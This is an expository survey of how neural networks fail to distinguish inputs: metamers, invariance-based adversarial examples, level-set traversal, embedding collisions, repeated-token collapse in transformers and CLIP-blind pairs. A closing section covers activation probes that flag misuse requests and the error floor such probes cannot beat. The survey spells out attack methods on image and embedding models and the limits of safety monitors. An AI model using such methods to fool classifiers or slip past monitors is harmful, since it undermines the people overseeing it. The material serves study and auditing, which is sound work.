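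A reversible network never discards anything, so its final state contains as many numbers as the image. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, ten of these numbers serve as the logits and the classifier ignores the other 774. Call the two parts z_s and z_n. To construct a new image, Jacobsen and colleagues take z_s from one image and z_n from another, and run the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s from image A, z_n from image B)

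This method is called metameric sampling. The new image has exactly the same logits as A, so if the logits contained everything people use to recognize the object, people should see the same object in both images.

The resulting image looked like B. This happened with handwritten digits from MNIST and with photographs from ImageNet, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed exactly the same. The unused numbers controlled the visible content almost completely, so one could combine nearly any content with any logits. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 percent, compared with 30.4 percent for the widely used ResNet18.

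Reversible networks are unusual, so Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152. They adjusted images by gradient descent for 3,000 steps until the images' logits approximately matched those of an unrelated photograph, and again the visible content could be almost anything. They judged the images by eye and did not count how often people would change the label, but the differences are so large that a count would probably add little.

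The result also shows that what a representation encodes depends heavily on the activation site. The reversible network's complete final state is an injective function of the image, so it encodes the entire image, including the classifier's blind spots. Only the logits lose the difference between an A and a B, because the classifier does not use that difference when it computes them from the final state.

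### Why training allows it

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which rewards them for giving the correct label a high probability. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that this goal is too easy to satisfy. Because the network is reversible, the information that an image x carries about its label y divides exactly into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The first term is the information the logits carry about the label, and the second is the information the unused numbers would add. Once the logits predict every training label, the second term is zero and training has nothing left to improve. This is true even if the logits depend on one feature that predicts the label and leave several others unused. On MNIST, a separate classifier given only the unused numbers had an error rate of 0.34 percent, slightly lower than the logits' 0.39 percent.

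The proposed remedy adds this separate classifier to the training. The classifier learns to predict the label from z_n, while the network learns to predict the label from z_s and to make the classifier fail. The network can succeed only by moving everything that reveals the label into the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the logits then remain as informative about the label as the image is, even if the images change. The proof assumes that z_n started with no information about the label, that the change gives it none, and that z_s and z_n together reveal no more about the label than they do separately.

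With the new loss, the error when classifying from the logits was 0.38 percent, almost the same as before, and the error when classifying from the unused numbers rose to 27.7 percent. Swapping z_n now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. The unused numbers still carried information about the digit, however, because guessing among ten digits would be wrong 90 percent of the time. By a standard bound (Fano's inequality), an error of 27.7 percent means they contained at least about 1.6 of the 3.3 bits that identify a digit. The theorem's first condition therefore did not hold.

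A harder test planted a shortcut. In one version of MNIST, each training image contained a single extra pixel whose position gave away the digit. In another, each digit had its own background texture. The test images had no extra pixel, or had textures assigned at random. All the networks made almost no errors on the training images, but their error rates on the test images were high:

| Network and loss | Extra pixel removed (%) | Textures shuffled (%) |
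|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| reversible, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| reversible, new loss | 34.7 | 60.0 |

For the same architecture, the new loss lowered the error by 22 and 14 points. This supports the claim that cross-entropy lets a network ignore the digit once it has a shortcut. The new loss only partly fixes the problem, since the network still misclassified most of the shuffled images.

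### When robustness makes the blind spots worse

The usual defence against perturbation-based examples is to train the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image. A network that gives the same answer to every input meets this requirement perfectly but fails to distinguish any inputs. Tramèr and colleagues show that useful networks can also miss differences that matter, though to a lesser degree.

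Their argument is about how to measure the size of a change. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, under that distance, every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. Ordinary distances between images are not aligned. Changing 20 pixels can turn a particular 3 into a 5, while shifting the same 3 slightly sideways changes many more pixels and leaves it a 3.

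Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true class. If we make the network's output constant only up to some distance below ε*, it may still misclassify the shifted 3, which is further away than ε*. Any distance large enough to include the shifted 3 also includes the 5, which the network must then classify as a 3.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task. With an aligned distance, we could classify every new input correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and using the label of the nearest example. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could define an aligned distance as 0 between two inputs in the same class and 1 otherwise.

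The argument shows that we can't get a perfect classifier just by enlarging the region in which the answer stays constant. It does not show that every network must have one fault or the other, since a perfect classifier would have neither.

To test whether existing defences had made networks too insensitive to changes that matter, Tramèr and colleagues constructed altered digits without using any network. For each of 100 test images, a program searched the training set for an image of a different digit that closely resembled it after a small rotation, shift or change of size. The program then made the test image more like this one, within a limit. One version limited the number of pixels changed, and the successful examples changed 26 pixels on average. Two others allowed every pixel to change, by up to 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

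Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. Attacks succeeded on 55 percent of the images with few changed pixels, 21 percent at a limit of 0.3, and 37 percent at 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand, and 88 percent of these succeeded at a limit of 0.4.

They then asked how often each network agreed with people on the images whose label had changed:

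| Network | Few pixels changed (%) | Limit of 0.3 (%) | Limit of 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| adversarially trained at a limit of 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47 | 0 | 8 |

All the defended networks did worse than the undefended one. The percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend in a further experiment. They trained networks with limits from 0 to 0.4, and those with larger limits agreed with people less often.

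One network comes with a proof that, for 87 percent of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically altered images, its answers matched the original labels 96 percent of the time but people's labels only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label even on images where the changes have made that label wrong.

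Such networks can score well on ordinary tests because datasets contain clues that are more robust than the true class. Suppose the true class depends on the sign of a number x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5, while another number x₂ is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the dataset. A classifier that reads only x₂ will be accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer, even though a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ alters the true class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is such a clue, because it helps to identify an 8 and changes little even when individual pixels change a lot.

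Rotating and shifting the training images made the defended networks agree with people more often, presumably by weakening such clues. Defended networks trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

### Evidence in the other direction

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize, which seems to contradict these results, but the two findings concern different preimages. Tramèr and colleagues mention a finding similar to the one about metamers, that in robust networks it is hard to find two images of different classes with nearly the same logits. As a 3 gradually becomes a 5, a robust network might lower its confidence in "3" from 95 to 60 percent without changing its answer. The altered image would be in the decision preimage of the original but far outside its logit preimage.

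Distance matters too. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked far away from any photograph. For each class, they considered all the images to which a network assigns that class with at least 90 percent confidence. They collected samples by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the confidence was high enough, and then measured in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

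d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 10.

For small colour images with 3,072 numbers each, the samples from a standard network had a ratio of about 3,060, while photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10. Across 18 networks, those that resisted small changes better had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. People could recognize the object in only a few of the samples, all from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks.

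So adversarial training with small limits seems to remove a great many meaningless images from a class, even if training with large limits adds wrong ones near the real images. However, a standard network needs only a slight push to become confident, so its samples keep most of the variation of the noise they started from. A high ratio therefore shows that there is a "cat" close to almost every noise image, not that "cats" fill most of the space, which ten classes that don't overlap could not all do. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people would recognize many images of cats that no camera would produce.

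### Following a level set

Metameric sampling needs a reversible network, and Tramèr and colleagues' attack needs similar training images. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, describe a method that works on most image classifiers. It starts from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moves towards a photograph of another, such as a dog, while the network stays confident that it sees a goose. They call this level set traversal, "level set" being another name for a preimage. Each round has four steps:

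1. Compute the gradient, the direction in which the network's loss for "goose" changes fastest.
2. Take the difference between the dog photograph and the current image, and remove the part of it that lies along the gradient.
3. Move part of the way in the direction that remains.
4. Make a small correction that raises the confidence in "goose", and stop if it has fallen too far below its starting value.

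The second step is easy to check on the linear unit 3x + 4y, whose gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Suppose we start at (1, 1), where the output is 7, and aim for (5, 0). The difference is (4, −1), and its component along the gradient is (0.96, 1.28). Removing that component leaves (3.04, −2.28), which takes us to (4.04, −1.28). The output there is still 12.12 − 5.12 = 7, and no other point on the line 3x + 4y = 7 is closer to the target. A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so the method has to take many small steps.

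Balasubramanian and colleagues used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with five target images from other classes. For a standard ResNet-50, the final images typically differed from their targets by 0.008 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of the 256 brightness levels. For example, people would see a dog in an image that the network still classified as a goose with high confidence.

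Compared with the dog photograph, such an image is an ordinary perturbation-based adversarial example. The new finding is that on a straight line from the goose to the final image, the network's average confidence in the original class was 0.96. With standard attacks, confidence is also high at both ends of such a line but drops almost to zero in between. The level set seems to be star-shaped, with an arm reaching from each photograph towards any image of another class. Not every point on an arm is an error, since an even blend of a goose and a dog does contain a goose.

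They also measured the average confidence across triangles formed by a photograph and two of its final images:

| Network | Confidence at the photograph | Average over the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Adversarial training made the region of high confidence much larger for ResNet-50, as Tramèr and colleagues would predict, but made little difference for DeiT-S, a vision transformer, once we allow for the lower starting confidence. It also left the final images further from their targets, sometimes with visible traces of the original. Balasubramanian and colleagues held only one class's confidence steady, so their sets are wider than logit preimages because the other 999 confidences could vary.

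### Unlike images with nearly the same embedding

Many current systems pass an image through a large pretrained network and use only the resulting vector, called an embedding. These systems cannot distinguish two images that have the same embedding. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024), Salman, Shams and Liu searched for such pairs in ImageBind, a model that maps images, text and other kinds of input to embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

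Researchers took two unrelated photographs, A and B, and adjusted the pixels of A by gradient descent until its embedding nearly matched B's. This took between 3,000 and 25,000 steps, and the result still looked just like A. An unmodified classifier built on ImageBind gave it B's label. This one altered image shows both that images that look the same can have very different embeddings and that images that look nothing alike can have almost identical ones. The method also worked on other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin.

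Salman and colleagues explain the matches partly by the fact that an image contains far more numbers than its embedding. That is true, but their altered images demonstrate the embedding's sensitivity to small changes. The search moved along directions to which the embedding was about 10,000 times as sensitive as to the directions that leave it unchanged. When tiny changes can move an image to almost any embedding, very different images will share embeddings. Reducing the sensitivity might remove these matches, but it wouldn't help with a network that ignores features altogether, such as the ten coordinates in the sphere example.

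Their evidence is mainly examples, though they report no failures. In their follow-up, *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) matched images to text embeddings instead. They tried 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens, along with a larger collection of texts, and report success with every one. Salvatore and colleagues found that images could be matched even to meaningless text in CLIP, a model of the same type. Images that matched a string of random letters varied in as many directions as images that matched "a photo of a bedroom", over 135,000 in both cases, and all of them looked like noise.

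### Searching for both faults at once

The two searches are similar enough that one program can do both. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) choose a unit in the network and an earlier stage, which can be the pixels. They find invariances by changing the earlier stage as much as possible while keeping the unit's response steady, and adversarial examples by changing the response as much as possible while keeping the earlier stage steady. Their evolutionary algorithm needs no gradients, so the method could also work on biological neurons.

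Changing the pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, while changing a middle or late layer altered texture or pose. Measuring difference only in pixels would have missed the changes in pose. In the main validation, however, the "invariant" images lowered the unit's response by 34 percent on average, which is a generous tolerance. They also held only one unit steady, not the whole activation, so the rest of the layer's response may well have changed.

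Researchers can test models that combine images and text by varying the text. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) rewords captions without changing their meaning, for example by adding "a photo of", and also changes their meaning by swapping an object, a colour or a number. A good model's score for how well the caption fits the image should stay steady when the meaning is kept and fall when it changes. Because the type of edit determines whether the difference matters, nobody has to label each result.

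A model can also give a confident answer while barely responding to the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six questions that Qwen3-VL-8B and two older models all answered wrongly with over 99 percent confidence, although the models' measured sensitivity to the image was close to zero.

### Can an activation be wrong?

All these searches assume that a network can make a mistake about its input, but under the preimage definition alone an activation can't misrepresent anything. If a picture of a dog produces an activation that otherwise comes only from pictures of geese, the activation encodes "a goose, or this dog", which is true of the dog.

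Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In the 1980s, Jerry Fodor used it to argue against theories in which a thought is about whatever causes it. If a cow on a dark night sometimes makes someone think "horse", such a theory implies that the thought means "horse, or cow on a dark night", so the person is right.

A possible reply comes from the definitions of adversarial examples, which describe the network and the truth with two separate functions. The preimage alone determines what the activation encodes, while the oracle determines what it ought to distinguish. An error is a disagreement between the two, so calling the dog a goose is a mistake even though what the activation encodes, "a goose, or this dog", is true.

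This works well for engineering, where someone has a task in mind, but it gives up the idea that the activation has a meaning of its own and could be wrong by that standard. In the example of digits with an extra pixel, "which digit is this?" and "where is the extra pixel?" have matching answers on every training image, so the training labels fit both questions equally well. A network that learned to use the pixel's position is wrong on the test images only because we meant the first question.

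Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simple algorithm can supply the standard if it explains the network well. That would lead to a different conclusion here, because the simplest account of this network may be that it reads the pixel, and by that standard it performs as it should. Their approach is better suited to finding out what the network is doing, and the oracle to checking whether that is what we wanted.

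The oracle also has limits. Forty people did not always agree about the altered digits, and an image of noise has no correct digit label. Tramèr and colleagues therefore let the oracle answer that an image has no label, and they do not count changes that lead to this answer. Under that rule, an image of noise that shares its activation with a photograph of a bear is not an invariance-based adversarial example. It may still be a blind spot if users need the network to tell a bear from noise.

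## Checking large models for blurred distinctions

Metamers and adversarial images come from searches that steer an input towards a network's weak points. Ordinary inputs can also produce nearly the same activation, and finding them takes no optimization. One starts from a distinction that matters and checks whether the network registers it:

1. List pairs of inputs that differ only in that respect, such as "The lamp is left of the sofa" and "The lamp is right of the sofa".
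2. For each pair, write variants whose differences don't matter, preferably with edits of the same size. Replacing "sofa" with "couch" also changes one word.
3. Measure the distance at the chosen site between the two members of each pair, and between each member and its harmless variants.
4. Ask the model a question to which the two members have different answers, and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right.

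The distance between harmless variants gives a scale for judging the other distances. If "left" and "right" put the activations 0.02 apart while "sofa" and "couch" put them 0.05 apart, the site is less sensitive to left versus right than to the choice of synonym. Scoring by pairs matters because a model that can't tell the two inputs apart will give both the same answer, so it will get half the questions right but none of the pairs. Random guessing between two options gets 25 percent of pairs right.

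Together, the distance and the behaviour suggest where the distinction gets lost:

| Distance within the pair | Does the model confuse the pair? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| small | yes | the loss is at this site or before it |
| small | no | later layers amplify the difference or get it by another route |
| large | yes | later layers ignore the difference |

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* shows that a model can detect some distinctions much better than others. CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, scored the true caption above an altered one 95.5 percent of the time when the edit swapped an object, 82.7 percent when it changed a colour, and 66.5 percent when it changed a number. A base-sized SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss, scored the true caption higher about 50 percent of the time for all three kinds of edit.

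### Long runs of repeated tokens

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, studied pairs of prompts that are identical except that one ends with an extra copy of the last token. They proved that the two last-token states get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, provided that information about position fades with distance.

The cause is that attention takes a weighted average over the tokens. Suppose a head attends equally to every digit in a sequence, half of them ones and half zeros, and we add another 1. The average rises by less and less as the sequence grows. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the available values just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, so the rise eventually disappears:

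| Digits | Average before | Average after | Stored value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5455 | 0.547 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5050 | 0.504 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.5010 | 0.500 |

This is compatible with the theorem that different prompts almost never collide. In exact arithmetic, the two averages differ at every length, but the gap can become arbitrarily small, and a computer rounds it away once it is small enough. Most of the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found were similar, differing only in blank lines at the end.

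Barbero and colleagues also describe a case where different inputs produce identical states. If a transformer has no information about position and every token can attend to every other, its states depend only on the proportions of the tokens, so it can't distinguish "10" from "1100". Real language models do have information about order, so their states for these inputs are not identical. Some differences don't fade as sequences get longer. The attention weights for the sequences 1010… and 0101… can stay equally far apart at any length, because the sequences differ at every position.

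In Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the researchers compared the last-layer states for a run of ones and the same run with one more added. At a length of about 50, the difference between the states was already close to the limit of the number format's precision. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied. This makes sense because the average of a run of ones is 1 regardless of its length. When the researchers asked the model to copy a long run of ones, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

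They ran the behavioural test on Gemini 1.5. Its errors in counting ones grew quickly with sequence length, even when they prompted it to work in steps and gave examples of counting in groups of five. For sequences with about 100 ones or more, it often answered "100". They suggest that the model was making a rough estimate instead of counting.

Rounding can't fully explain these errors. If two states merge, the model must give the wrong count for at least one of them, but that only accounts for confusing 150 with 151. A model that answers "100" for 150 has probably failed to compute the count.

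The copying errors seem to have another cause as well. When asked for the last digit of a run of ones ending in a zero, Gemini began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. It did much better when the zero came first and the question asked for the first digit. Barbero and colleagues explain this by counting the routes through which a token can influence the final state. With two layers and five tokens, the first token has five routes to the last position, one through each position after the first layer, while the last token has only one. This gives an upper limit on a token's influence, under the simplifying assumption that the attention weights don't depend on the input.

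Adding the hint "It's not necessarily a 1, check carefully" helped considerably. The hint doesn't contain the answer, so the zero must still have been available somewhere in the network. The problem was therefore in how attention gathered the information, and better instructions could partly fix it. For the extra copy of a token in Gemma, however, the measurements suggest that numerical precision was the cause.

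Both models date from 2024, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence about current models. The theorem applies to any model that meets its conditions, although Barbero and colleagues concede that rotary position encodings, the kind Gemma uses, don't always fade with distance. They expect that limiting some attention to a window of nearby tokens, as Gemma 2 already does, will help. A model can also avoid counting by running code, but it still has to copy the sequence into the program correctly.

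### Images that CLIP embeds alike

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched in the other direction, starting from small distances and looking for differences that matter. They compared photographs from two large collections using CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. They kept pairs with cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. A similarity above 0.95 is a cosine distance below 0.05, so at a tolerance of 0.1 each image is in the other's ε-preimage.

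They then inspected the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. They also tested models that combined an image encoder with a language model, and only GPT-4V and Gemini got more than 25 percent of the pairs right.

To see which details were hard for the models, they sorted the questions into nine groups, including orientation, counting, colour and viewpoint, and tested CLIP models on 15 image pairs from each. OpenAI's original model matched both images to their captions in 19.3 percent of pairs. The best model reached 39.3 percent, and one with 5 billion parameters reached 33.3 percent. Larger models and more training data helped only with colour and the state of objects. A larger SigLIP model scored 37.8 percent, although the base-sized one scored at chance on altered captions,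 so a good result on one kind of pair doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

OpenAI's CLIP was bound to do badly here because Tong and colleagues had used it to choose the images. The score shows that such pairs exist and what they are like, but not how common they are.

Tong and colleagues suspected that the encoder limited the performance of the models built on it. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP use CLIP as their encoder, and their accuracy across the nine groups correlated with CLIP's at over 0.7. That fits the explanation, but nine groups are few, and orientation could be hard for CLIP and for the models built on it for separate reasons.

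### Where the detail goes

CLIP produces one vector for the whole image and another for each small patch. Tong and colleagues compared only the whole-image vectors, but LLaVA-1.5 receives the 576 patch vectors. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, therefore asked whether the patches still contain the missing details. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, whose training had left CLIP's weights unchanged:

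| Test | CLIP, pairs correct (%) | LLaVA-1.5, pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| object left or right of another | 1.9 | 93.2 |
| object on or under another | 23.3 | 52.4 |
| Tong and colleagues' questions | 14.0 | 36.0 |

On the left-or-right test, CLIP was correct on 49.0 percent of individual images but only 1.9 percent of pairs. These two figures mean that it chose the same caption for both images in about 94 percent of pairs, so it was not guessing at random.

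LLaVA's success shows that the patch vectors distinguish left from right. Li, Koh and Du then trained a version of LLaVA that received only the whole-image vector. It got 8.7 percent of pairs right, compared with 68.9 percent for a version trained the same way on the patches. So most of the loss happens when CLIP reduces the image to a single vector. That vector may still contain some of the information in a form that neither cosine similarity nor LLaVA can easily use. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) makes this point about CLIP's matching scores, which mainly reflect information that is linearly readable.

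A single vector can hold the detail if the input indicates which detail to keep. Li, Koh and Du turned LLaVA into a model that produces one vector per image. The model got 95.1 percent of the left-or-right pairs right when it was given the question first, and none without the question.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that the language model can also make up for weak image features. When they restricted how much information the image vectors could take in from one another, the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

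In other tasks, the language model is the weak point. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested open models on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The models did far worse than a direct readout of their own encoders, and often scored close to chance, even though the visual information remained readable throughout the network. Training only the language model helped more than training only the encoder or only the connecting layers.

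Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, traced this layer by layer in three models. They could decode the evidence for the right answer from the middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. Swapping states between inputs changed the answer only in the late layers. When they progressively blurred the images, many answers stayed the same and still counted as correct, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the detail in question.

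*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* reports a similar result for 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL barely responded to changes in the image. A linear probe on each model's own encoder could tell altered images from originals with 72 to 79 percent accuracy. The paper subtracts the share of answers that changed from this accuracy and gets a gap of 66 to 71 points. That exaggerates the effect, because guessing would score 50 percent. The probe also only had to detect that an image was altered, which is easier than identifying the detail the question is about. Still, the encoder clearly registered changes that had almost no effect on the answers.

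### How newer models do on images

Wizwand's *vision understanding* page, which collects published results, lists GPT-5 at 86.33 percent on Tong and colleagues' test. The page doesn't specify whether this is the share of questions or pairs answered correctly. Unless it is an average over several runs, it must be the share of questions, because 259 out of 300 questions is 86.33 percent and no whole number of pairs out of 150 is. In that case, GPT-5 got 41 questions wrong and between 73 and 86 percent of the pairs right. People still do better, answering 95.7 percent of questions correctly, but most of the gap has closed.

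Newer tests are harder. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 79.7 percent on mirror perception and 65.4 percent on colour, but only 27.5 percent on counting. Qwen-3.8 Max had similar scores, with 22.9 percent on counting. These scores don't show whether the encoder loses the number of objects or the language model fails to count them. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher scores on a general index of ability also did better on its questions, so some blind spots seem to shrink as models improve.

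A model can score well on familiar images by remembering the answers. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses classic optical illusions, including versions edited to make the usual answer wrong. For example, a model may have learned that the two lines in a famous drawing are equal, but it should change its answer if someone lengthens one of them. Many models gave the same answer anyway, so testing them only on the original images would have made their perception seem accurate.

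### Video encoders and camera movement

Videos can differ in ways that no single frame shows, such as which way the camera is moving. Some of these differences are hard even for people to see. For example, zooming in can look much like moving forward. In *Fovea-JEPA*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2.1, an encoder that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a classifier on its output to recognize 15 camera movements from eight frames per clip.

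Playing a clip backwards reverses the direction of movement but keeps nearly everything else in the scene, so the two versions make a convenient matched pair. Shi and colleagues added reversed clips to the training data, swapping labels such as "left" and "right". They did the same for VGGT, a network built to recover three-dimensional geometry.

V-JEPA's overall accuracy rose from 76.7 to 80.0 percent, but its accuracy on pairs fell by 3.8 points for tilting the camera up or down and 3.1 points for moving it sideways. VGGT improved on every type of movement, although it remained slightly less accurate overall. Shi and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA underrepresents some geometric cues. A system that uses VGGT when V-JEPA seems likely to be wrong got 83.5 percent of clips right, compared with 80.1 percent for V-JEPA alone.

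Shi and colleagues infer the "geometric blind spots" from a classifier's mistakes, but another classifier might find the missing cues in the same activations. The evidence that the problem lies in the encoder is therefore weaker than the term suggests. They could test this by comparing the distance between V-JEPA's activations for a clip and its reversal with the distance between those for the clip and a slightly cropped copy.

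General-purpose models do much worse. On 464 film clips from another test, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the camera movement 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.1 percent for the classifier on V-JEPA. The classifier had trained on related examples, which gave it an advantage, but even ShotVL-7B, a language model specialized in film shots, reached only 62.9 percent.

### Histories that lead to the same place

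The tests so far use pairs of inputs that a network should distinguish. Sometimes a network should instead treat two different inputs alike, such as two taxi routes that end at the same corner and so leave the driver with the same choices.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test for both. They consider worlds with a finite number of states, in which each token moves the world from one state to another. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. This partitions the histories by what can follow them, and the researchers ask whether a model trained on such sequences has learned the same partition.

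Next-token predictions alone are a poor guide to whether a model blurs distinctions. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a model that always gives every column the same probability encodes nothing about the board. Yet more than 99 percent of its moves are legal, because columns are rarely full. Two boards may also allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible hundreds of moves later.

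Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations:

- To test merging, they take two histories that lead to the same state and sample 30 continuations from the model after one of them. The model fails if any token in any of these has a probability of 1 percent or less after the other history.
- To test separation, they take histories that lead to different states and find the shortest continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also treats as possible only after the right one. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are real.

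Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions between points in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections, and the origins and destinations came from real taxi pickups and drop-offs. Each sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by moves such as "north" and "east". A state consists of the current intersection and the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

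| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Merging | Separation, precision | Separation, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 percent of new trips, yet it did badly on both new tests. A linear probe could usually recover the current intersection from the model's last layer, so the location was mostly present in the activation, but the model did not use it consistently when predicting what could come next.

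But some of the low recall may not be a fault. A model trained only on shortest routes should give a roundabout route a low probability even if it correctly encodes every street on that route. The test counts this low probability as a failure to recognize a legal continuation.

Detours are a fairer test, because any legal route to the destination counts as a success. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of the shortest-route model's chosen turns with random legal ones, its success rate fell from 99 to 69 percent. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes would have contained a detour, and the model must have failed on nearly all of them. The model trained on random walks still succeeded on 97 percent of routes when half the turns were detours.

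That model had failed to merge half of the states, which evidently did little harm here. The merging test is strict, since a model can fail it when a probability falls from 1.1 to 0.9 percent. But the failures show how small differences can grow. When Vafa and colleagues checked only one turn ahead, this model passed every time, so the traces of the earlier route had no visible effect until later turns.

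They also tried to draw the map implied by this model's routes, but it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map stayed much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games almost never merged histories that led to the same board, while one trained on random legal games did so 98 percent of the time. Expert games, like shortest routes, cover only a small part of the possible sequences, so a model can predict them well from patterns that fail on other games.

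Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further clues consistently in only 21 percent of cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, so that figure doesn't describe current models. But the method needs only a model's answers, not its activations, so anyone can repeat it on a newer model.

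## Auditing a distinction that safety depends on

Companies that run large AI models try to catch requests for help with cyberattacks and other serious harm. Having another language model read every request is expensive. A probe adds much less computation because it uses activations the main model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes built for Google's models, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests probes that score each token as it arrives. If a harmful request and a harmless one produce the same activation, a probe that reads that activation must give them the same score.

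### The lowest possible error

The best a classifier can do is choose the more common label in each class of inputs that share an activation. It is then wrong about the rest of the class, so no rule can have an error rate below

Σ_z min(P(z, harmful), P(z, harmless))

Here P(z, harmful) is the probability that an input is harmful and produces the activation z.

Suppose 100 people ask exactly the same question about how a piece of malware spreads. Ninety of them defend networks, and ten want to attack one. The text is identical, so the activation is too. Letting the question through misses 10 harmful requests, and flagging it blocks 90 harmless ones. Flagging a random share q of the requests gives 10(1 − q) + 90q = 10 + 80q errors on average, which is never less than 10. A better probe or a larger model wouldn't help. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) makes the general point that whether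 a request is harmful depends on its text, the person's intent and the context, such as whether the person has authorization. A probe can use only what the text reveals about intent and context.

The total error can hide how bad this is. Here the same class is part of a set of 1,000 requests:

| Class | Harmless | Harmful | Best decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 890 | 0 | let through | 0 |
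| B | 90 | 10 | let through | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 | flag | 0 |

The classifier's error rate is only 1 percent, but it misses half of the harmful requests. If missing one is more than nine times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless request, flagging class B is better, because it catches all 20 harmful requests while blocking 9 percent of the harmless ones.

Requests with different wording almost never produce identical activations in a language model, so the formula gives a limit near zero when applied to activations. But most probes reduce the activation to a single score. The formula also applies to the score, and far more requests share a score than share an activation.

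### How to run the audit

An audit checks whether one named distinction survives at the place where a classifier looks for it:

1. State the distinction precisely enough that two people would label the same requests alike. "Harmful" is too vague, but "asks for help installing malware on someone else's computer, rather than removing it" is usable.
2. Take activations from exactly the site the classifier reads, including the layer, the token position and any averaging over tokens.
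3. Collect matched pairs of requests that differ in this respect and as little else as possible.
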